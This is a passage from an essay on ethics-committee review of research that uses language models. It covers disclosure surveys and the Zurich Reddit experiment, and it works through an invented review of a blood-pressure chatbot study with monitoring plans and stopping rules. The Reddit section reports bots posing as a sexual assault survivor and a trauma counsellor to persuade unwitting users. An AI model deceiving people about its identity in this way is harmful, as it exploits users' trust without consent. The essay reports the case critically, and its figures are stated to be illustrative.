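Review prevents a problem only if the team discloses the use of a model, the committee notices the problem, and the team then fixes it:

share of problems prevented = share disclosed × share noticed × share fixed

Suppose teams disclose 40% of their problematic uses of language models, reviewers notice 60% of the problems in those uses, and teams fix 90% of the problems reviewers notice. Review then prevents about 22% of all the problems. Training reviewers to notice 80% would raise this to 29%. Getting teams to disclose 80% of the uses instead would raise it to 43%, if the additional problems are as easy to notice and fix.

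The figures above are invented, because nobody seems to have measured the real ones. According to Eto's website, the risk tool was validated at more than 23 institutions and improved reviewers' confidence by 21%. The website doesn't give the number of reviewers, explain how they rated their confidence or mention whether there was a comparison group. More importantly, a reviewer with a long list of official-looking questions may feel more confident and still miss the one dangerous feature of a protocol. In the autism study described in the previous section, clinicians' confidence didn't depend on whether the system was right.

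The evidence for the three-stage framework is similar. Eto, Miller and colleagues presented it at more than 28 institutions and conferences, revised it in response to comments, and report that at least 21 institutions have adopted or adapted it. Attendees were grateful and said they felt more confident. This shows that committees want help and find the framework usable.

Eto, Miller and colleagues criticise a pilot of AI questions at the US Department of Veterans Affairs because it measured reviewers' attitudes, such as how easy they found the assessment, but didn't show whether the questions changed decisions or protected participants better. This objection applies equally to their own framework. They also object that researchers could simply declare their system transparent, while reviewers had no criteria for judging the answer.

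Researchers could test the new form directly without much difficulty. They could write a protocol with ten planted problems, such as a chatbot with no plan for crises or an error rate from a different model, randomly give half of a group of reviewers the form, and count how many problems each reviewer found. If the percentage of problems found has a standard deviation of about 20 points across reviewers, 28 reviewers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point improvement. The protocol should also contain some features that look alarming but are harmless, because a form that makes reviewers object to everything would delay good studies.

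### What researchers leave out

In late 2023, Kapania and colleagues studied whether researchers tell ethics committees that they use language models. Of the 50 human-computer interaction researchers who completed the survey, 30 had encountered ethical challenges with language models in their research. Data privacy was the most common challenge, followed by authorship and harmful output. However, most of the 16 researchers interviewed saw no need to tell the ethics committee that they used a model.

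Some researchers didn't disclose their use of a language model because they regarded it as an everyday tool, like a spelling checker. Others hadn't planned to use one when they applied for ethics approval. Those who did disclose it argued that the risk was minimal because it was no greater than in daily life (see "Toxic and dangerous output"). Even researchers who wanted to address ethical concerns didn't always know how. One was worried about bias but didn't know which biases the model had or how to look for them.

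The sample was small, is now three years old, and was recruited partly through the team's own contacts. Committees have since published guidance and added questions, so disclosure has probably improved, but the wording of those questions still matters. The first answer on Michigan's form combines "no use of AI technology" with use limited to supporting tasks. Michigan explains that supporting tasks are jobs such as drafting documents, and that analysing research data requires a "yes". But a researcher who considers coding interviews a supporting task could choose the wrong answer in good faith.

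A list of concrete tasks on the form would leave less room for this. Committees could ask whether a model will transcribe recordings, label data, choose participants, write anything participants read, or answer in place of people. They could also ask the team to report any such use that it adds later.

### The Reddit experiment

An ethics committee at the University of Zurich noticed a problem with an experiment but couldn't make the researchers fix it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers tested whether AI could change people's minds on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the researchers' bots posted more than a thousand comments. Some bots posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor, or a Black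 man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The forum's users didn't know they were in a study or talking to a machine.

The ethics committee of the university's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences considered the project in April 2024. According to Swissinfo, the project was one of four studies that a researcher presented together, and the only one with AI bots. A university spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). The committee advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules.

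The spokesperson added that such assessments are recommendations, not legally binding. The researchers didn't follow the advice, according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning as ethics committee moves to stricter review* (2025). The lead researcher received a formal warning, and the university promised more rigorous review of future studies. An earlier Retraction Watch report, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), reports that the university stood by its approval of the study. The committee's exact decision is unclear, but the experiment went ahead despite its concerns.

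The committee had identified the main ethical problems more than six months before the first comments appeared, so a better checklist would have made little difference. It couldn't make its advice binding, and it had no way to find out in time that the team was ignoring it. A US committee reviewing a study under the Common Rule could have required the changes. It could also have waived informed consent if the study met the rule's conditions for a waiver, so binding powers don't guarantee a different outcome.

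Samia Hurst, a bioethicist on Switzerland's national advisory commission on biomedical ethics, said in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that research participants provide a service, so researchers have to inform them about potential risks, even low ones. Reddit's users never had the chance to decline to take part. Someone who confided in the supposed trauma counsellor might reasonably feel deceived even if the conversation did no lasting harm.

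A committee that can only advise can still ask researchers to respond in writing to each recommendation before the study starts, and ask the head of department or the funder to withhold support until they do. For research on an online platform, it can also ask the researchers to get written permission from the moderators. This would have revealed the conflict with the forum's rules before any bot posted.

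### Language models as aids to committees

Committees with too many protocols and too little expertise may want to use language models themselves. Eto, Miller and colleagues describe three published efforts. One team built a tool that drafts applications, and another proposed specialised models that screen submissions before people review them. A third trained an open model further so that researchers could find ethical problems before applying. Eto, Miller and colleagues object that this work focuses on efficiency and doesn't help human reviewers judge the risks and benefits of an AI study.

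A language model is well suited to some of the routine work of ethics review, such as checking whether the consent form and the protocol give the same number of visits, or whether the team has named a model version. A person can confirm each answer in seconds. But deciding whether a risk is reasonable depends on values as well as facts, and the Common Rule leaves that decision to a committee whose members have varied backgrounds. Even human experts invited by the committee can't vote, so a model's assessment can only be advice.

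Screening also creates an opportunity for over-reliance. Suppose a reviewer working alone notices 60% of the serious problems in a protocol, and a model notices 50%. If the two work independently, together they notice 80%:

1 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.8

If the reviewer instead starts from the model's list, accepts everything on it and finds only 10% of the problems the model missed, the total falls to 55%, which is worse than the committee would do without the model. Members should therefore write down their own concerns before they see the model's. A committee can measure the effect with the planted-problem protocol described above by giving some reviewers the model's list at the start and others only after they have finished their own.

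Another problem arises when both researchers and ethics committees use language models. A protocol written with a model can contain fabrications, and Resnik and colleagues are concerned about such errors in background research on the safety of a drug or device. They cite the death of Ellen Roche, who inhaled hexamethonium in a study at Johns Hopkins University, as an example of what can happen when researchers don't review the earlier literature thoroughly. If a model overlooks an old report of lung damage while drafting a protocol, a similar model that screens the protocol may overlook it too. A specialist should independently search for evidence on the main safety claims rather than start from the protocol's reference list.

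Protocols can contain unpublished ideas, trade secrets and details about small groups of patients. Committee members shouldn't paste them into a public chatbot, and a committee that uses a model should tell applicants which service it uses and what data the provider keeps. The committee should also meet the standard it sets for researchers by using a fixed model version, recording the output and naming the person who checked it.

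## A worked review of one study: consent, monitoring and stopping rules

The following study and its error rates are invented. A university team wants to know whether a chatbot helps people who take tablets for high blood pressure understand their condition. It plans to have 300 adults use the chatbot for four weeks, 200 in English and 100 in Spanish. Sixty of them will then give 45-minute interviews. A program will transcribe the interviews, and a language model will code the transcripts, for example by marking where someone describes changing how they take their tablets.

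### The first submission

The team's first protocol describes the chatbot like this:

> Participants will use our AI wellness assistant, powered by ChatGPT, as often as they like. It provides evidence-based information and does not give medical advice. Accuracy and fairness are essential in health communication, and the team takes both seriously. Staff will review conversations regularly. AI will transcribe and code the interviews, and a researcher will verify the results. The risks are no greater than those of looking up health information online.

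San Diego State University's *Using AI in Human Subjects Research* warns that AI-written applications often explain why a topic matters without describing what the team will do. The sentence about accuracy and fairness has this problem, whether or not AI wrote it.

The word "wellness" is also a problem. According to UMass Lowell's *Human Subjects Research Involving Artificial Intelligence*, whether a tool is a medical device depends on its intended use, not on such labels. A chatbot that discusses treatment for high blood pressure is hard to describe as general wellness. If the chatbot is a device under test and the study poses a significant risk, the team needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration before starting the study.

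The reviewer sends the protocol back with these questions:

1. Which version of the model will you use, with what instructions and source documents?
2. Why is this not a medical device?
3. How many replies do you expect the chatbot to send, and how many will be wrong or dangerous?
4. Who reads the conversations, how soon, and for how many hours a week?
5. What happens if someone writes at 11 p.m. that she has chest pain?
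6. Are the answers as good in Spanish as in English?
7. Whom can participants ask instead of the chatbot?
8. Does payment depend on how much they use it?
9. Who checks the transcripts and codes, and against what?
10. What would make you switch the chatbot off?

The reviewer also asks for 50 complete test conversations. WCG says a committee should be comfortable with simulated conversations before it approves a chatbot.

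### How many bad replies to expect

How much participants use a chatbot varies widely between studies. In *ChatGPT-Based Chatbot for Help Quitting Smoking via Text Messaging* (Abroms, Wysota and colleagues, 2025), participants sent an average of 14.5 messages in four weeks, compared with 260 in the Therabot trial. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, the median was 157 exchanges in two weeks, but participants earned $50 a week for using the chatbot for at least an hour. Paying participants to use a chatbot produces more data but also exposes them to more errors, which is why the reviewer asked about payment.

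Suppose each participant receives 100 replies, or 30,000 in total. Suppose also that one reply in 2,000 is dangerous, meaning that it could injure someone who followed it, and that one in 100 is false but unlikely to injure anyone. The 1-in-100 rate is cautious for a chatbot that answers from approved documents. Abroms and colleagues found no advice that contradicted US guidelines in 328 replies, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.9%.

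A filter blocks 60% of the dangerous replies before participants see them, but none of the replies that are false but not dangerous, because a false sentence about salt looks much like a true one. In the first submission, one research assistant had ten hours a week to read the conversations, which is less than five seconds per reply. The table compares two more realistic plans.

| | Dangerous replies | Other false replies |
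|---|---|---|
| The model writes | 15 | 300 |
| The filter blocks | 9 | 0 |
| Participants receive | 6 | 300 |
| Staff find by reading all 30,000 replies (250 hours) | 3 | 90 |
| Staff find by reading 4,500 selected replies (75 hours) | 3 | 61 |

In both plans, staff miss most of the false replies and find the rest only after participants have read them. A participant has a 63% chance of receiving at least one false reply. Monitoring can reveal problems and limit the harm, but the team has to prevent most errors before anyone enrols.

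### When one safeguard undermines another

Checking more replies tires staff, so they miss more problems. In the first plan, staff spend 30 seconds on each reply and notice half of the dangerous ones and 30% of the false ones. In the second, they spend a minute on each of 3,000 replies about medicines, symptoms, pregnancy or self-harm, and on each of 1,500 chosen at random from the rest. The 3,000 include four of the six dangerous replies and 90 of the false ones. Because they read fewer replies, staff notice 80% of the dangerous ones they read and 60% of the false ones.

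The selective plan is better because it finds as many dangerous replies in under a third of the time. This result depends on the assumption about tiredness. If staff could read everything and still notice 80%, they would find about five of the six dangerous replies instead of three. The team should therefore measure the catch rate with planted errors. Olisaeloka and colleagues also doubt that manual review of every interaction is workable at scale, and suggest using filters to choose what people read.

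A stricter filter can wrongly cut some participants off from the chat. Suppose a filter on participants' own messages detects nearly every crisis but also flags 0.3% of harmless messages in English and 0.9% in Spanish. If each flag closed the chat, 26% of English speakers and 60% of Spanish speakers would lose access at least once because of a false alarm. Clare R, a therapy chatbot in the review by Olisaeloka and colleagues, deliberately flags too much for human review and blocks further use when it detects a safety concern.

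The team should copy the over-flagging but not the blocking of participants' messages. A flag on a participant's message brings up crisis contacts and alerts a nurse while the conversation continues. At five minutes each, the roughly 150 false alarms take about 12 hours of staff time, which is worth spending to avoid cutting people off. The team can still replace the chatbot's dangerous replies with an approved message, since participants can still say what they want.

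A third conflict is over whether the chatbot should cite sources. Without sources, participants can't check an answer, but a citation can make a wrong answer more convincing, as it did for the dermatology physicians described earlier. In the smoking study, 12 of 17 participants already said they trusted the chatbot's replies. Olisaeloka and colleagues mention another chatbot that cited articles that don't exist.

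The chatbot should show the relevant passage from an approved leaflet, word for word, above its own explanation. If it finds no passage, it should say so and give the pharmacist's number. It should refer all questions about doses, missed tablets or stopping a medicine to the pharmacist. Participants will find this less helpful, and some may ask a public chatbot instead, but the study shouldn't give unchecked dosing advice to prevent that.

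### The revised protocol

The revised protocol names a dated model version and includes the chatbot's full instructions and the 40 leaflets it draws on. It drops the word "wellness", limits the chatbot to explaining those leaflets and states why the team thinks the chatbot is or isn't a medical device. Payment doesn't depend on use of the chatbot. The chat is open from 8 a.m. to 10 p.m., and outside those hours it shows emergency numbers. Everyone keeps their usual care and can call a pharmacist.

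Before enrolment, the team asks the chatbot the same 750 questions in each language, and clinicians judge all 1,500 replies. The table lists what the committee requires for each risk.

| Risk | Expected failure | Evidence requested | Threshold | Condition of approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | A polite reply delays urgent care | The 1,500 test replies | No dangerous reply gets past the filter | Fix any failure and repeat the whole test |
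| Hallucination in replies | A false statement about a medicine | The same replies, compared with the leaflets | At most 2% false in either language | Dosing questions go to the pharmacist |
| Hallucination in transcripts | Invented sentences during pauses | 300 random ten-second segments of audio in each language | No invented text | Otherwise, check that language's transcripts in full; keep the audio until then |
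| Bias in coding | The model misses more themes in Spanish | Human codes for 300 random excerpts in each language | Miss rates differ by less than 10 points | Otherwise, people code the Spanish interviews |
| Over-reliance by participants | Someone changes their tablets because of a reply | A weekly question about medicine changes | Any "yes" | The pharmacist calls within one working day |
| Over-reliance by staff | Checkers approve replies without reading them | 50 planted errors in copies of old conversations | Staff catch at least 35 | Otherwise, halve the workload and recheck |

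Even if 1,500 test replies included no dangerous ones, the true rate of dangerous replies could still be as high as about one in 500. The committee therefore approves 30 participants first, followed by three groups of 90, with a report after each group. The first 30 should receive about 3,000 replies. If the chatbot produces dangerous replies at the assumed rate, there is a 55% chance that none will appear in this stage, so their absence would justify continuing the study but not relaxing the monitoring.

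### What participants are told

Rutgers' *AI in Human Subjects Research* (2025) recommends a sixth-grade reading level for consent forms. Its sample wording warns of incorrect or offensive output, tells people what to do about it and offers an alternative without AI. The University of Michigan also wants participants to know about bias or unequal impacts. The team's form uses these ideas:

> You will be chatting with a computer program, not a person. It can make mistakes. In four weeks, most people will probably get at least one wrong answer. Do not start, stop or change a medicine because of what it tells you. Call our pharmacist first. The program may sometimes write something rude, upsetting or unsafe. If it does, press "Report" and one of our staff will call you. You can stop using it at any time and ask the pharmacist your questions instead. We will still pay you in full. The program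 may work less well for some people, for example if you write in Spanish or use slang. We test for this, but we may not find every problem. Nobody checks the answers before you see them. A filter blocks some unsafe answers and misses others. Every day, our staff read messages about medicines, symptoms, pregnancy and self-harm, and a few others picked at random. They will not read most of your messages. If you write about an emergency or about hurting yourself, the program should show you numbers to call, and a nurse should read your message within two hours. The program may miss it. Do not wait for us. Call 911. The company that runs the AI keeps your messages for 30 days, and people who work there may read them. One program will type up your interview, and another will sort what you say by topic. People will check part of this work.

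Two published examples of consent wording make promises that would be false in this study. San Diego State University's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Human Subjects Research Informed Consent Template* states that "All AI outputs will be reviewed by researchers". Sample wording from the University of Kentucky similarly says that a human researcher will verify all AI-generated findings. Researchers could keep both promises in a small study where AI only summarises data. Here, a participant who believed them might trust a dangerous reply because she thought someone had approved it.

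The paragraph about the company is based on a warning in the University of Wisconsin–La Crosse's *IRB Tipsheet* that a provider's employees may monitor content even when customers have switched off its use for training. UMass Lowell advises against promising protections the team can't verify, so the 30-day limit belongs in the form only if the contract guarantees it.

The first 30 participants need a different version of the consent form, because staff will read all their messages. With both versions, a staff member goes through the form with each person and asks, "Who checks an answer before you see it?" Anyone who doesn't reply "nobody" needs a further explanation before signing. NC State University's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Generative AI (GAI)* doesn't allow an AI tool to obtain consent on its own, unless the committee has waived consent or the study is exempt.

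### The monitoring plan

Abroms and colleagues told participants that staff would monitor conversations twice a week. In *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance*, a study of a mental health chatbot in Berlin, two researchers also read transcripts twice a week, but the study didn't measure how many problems the safety system missed or how many false alarms it raised. With reviews on Mondays and Thursdays, a dangerous reply sent on Thursday evening could go unnoticed for four days, which is too long if the reply persuaded someone to stop taking her tablets.

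The wellness pilot's clinicians reviewed every alert within two hours. Boston Children's Hospital's *Requirements for Mental Health Safety Plans in Research Protocols Policy/Procedure* (2025) distinguishes safety plans that require a response within 24 hours from those that allow 48 hours to five days. The team likewise sets different response times for different problems.

| What staff check | How often | Who acts |
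|---|---|---|
| Alerts about self-harm, abuse or a medical emergency | Within two hours while the chat is open | The nurse on duty, who phones if the message meets a written threshold |
| Replies on the high-risk topics, and any that participants report | Every day, including weekends | The pharmacist, who corrects errors with the participant directly |
| 225 random replies in each language per group of 90 | Twice a week | Two readers, with a clinician to settle disagreements |
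| Answers to 20 fixed test questions | Every morning | The engineer, who looks for signs that the model has changed |
| Errors, blocked replies and false alarms by language | Every week | The lead researcher and a physician outside the team |

Staff read every reply for the first 30 participants. This adds about 43 hours but shows whether the high-risk topics contain most of the serious errors.

The plan needs to define adverse events and dangerous replies separately. The Oregon Public Health IRB (2026) defines an adverse event as any unfavourable medical occurrence, physical or psychological, during someone's participation, whether or not the study caused it. A participant's broken wrist therefore counts, but a reply telling someone with chest pain to rest doesn't count if she ignored it and called an ambulance. The team records both so that it can act on a dangerous reply before anyone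 is hurt. Within two working days, it reports to the committee any serious, unexpected harm that may be related to the chatbot.

### What pauses the study

Any one of these events pauses the chatbot for everyone:

- A participant suffers serious harm, and the chatbot may have contributed.
- A reply encourages self-harm or discourages someone from seeking emergency care.
- A dangerous fault returns after the team thought it had fixed it.
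- Staff confirm a third dangerous reply of any kind within one group of 90.
- Five or more of the 225 random replies in either language are false.
- The fixed test questions suggest that the provider has changed the model.
- No qualified person is available to answer alerts.

At the assumed rates, staff would confirm about one dangerous reply in each group of 90, and the third-reply rule would pause a group unnecessarily about 8% of the time. If dangerous replies were twice as common, the rule would pause a group about 32% of the time, and if they were five times as common, about 87%. A limit of two would catch more problems but would also pause about a quarter of the groups unnecessarily. A limit of three is reasonable because a single reply of the most dangerous kinds is enough to trigger a pause.

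The nurse or pharmacist on duty can switch the chatbot off without asking the lead researcher, who has an interest in keeping the study running. Participants then see a short explanation and the pharmacist's phone number. The team can switch the chatbot back on only after finding and fixing the cause, repeating the 1,500-reply test and getting the committee's approval for any change. If the team can't find the cause, or the same problem pauses the study again, the chatbot part of the study ends.

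### Changing the model or the prompt

Michigan State University requires approval for every change to non-exempt research, however minor. UMass Lowell recommends keeping the model version fixed, seeking approval before changes that affect risk or procedures, and pausing enrolment for material changes. The size of an edit is a poor guide to its risk, because a single new sentence in a prompt can alter thousands of replies.

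But if correcting a phone number takes three weeks, participants will keep calling the wrong one. The best solution is for the committee to approve a short list of routine corrections in advance, so that making one doesn't count as changing the protocol.

| Change | What the team must do |
|---|---|
| Switching the chatbot off or blocking a topic to remove an immediate danger | Act at once, then report it |
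| Correcting a phone number or updating a leaflet, as listed in the protocol | Record it, repeat 100 test questions and include it in the next report |
| Rewording the chatbot's instructions or changing a filter's threshold | Get an amendment approved, with new test results |
| Moving to a new model version | Pause, repeat the full test and get an amendment approved |
| Giving dosing advice, recruiting teenagers or letting the output guide treatment | Make a new submission |

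The University of Illinois' *OPRS SOP 406* allows an amendment to get expedited review, where appropriate, instead of waiting for a full meeting. For emergency changes, the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Changes to Eliminate an Apparent Immediate Hazard to Subjects* requires a report within 14 business days, or five for investigational devices.

The University of Washington's *School of Medicine Research using Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asks researchers to consider whether a change in the model could affect a participant's decision to stay in the study. If a new version is worse in Spanish, for example, the team should tell Spanish-speaking participants and ask whether they want to continue. If the provider withdraws the old version while a group is using it, that group finishes without the chatbot, and the new version starts with the next group. Otherwise, the team couldn't tell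 which model had produced that group's results.
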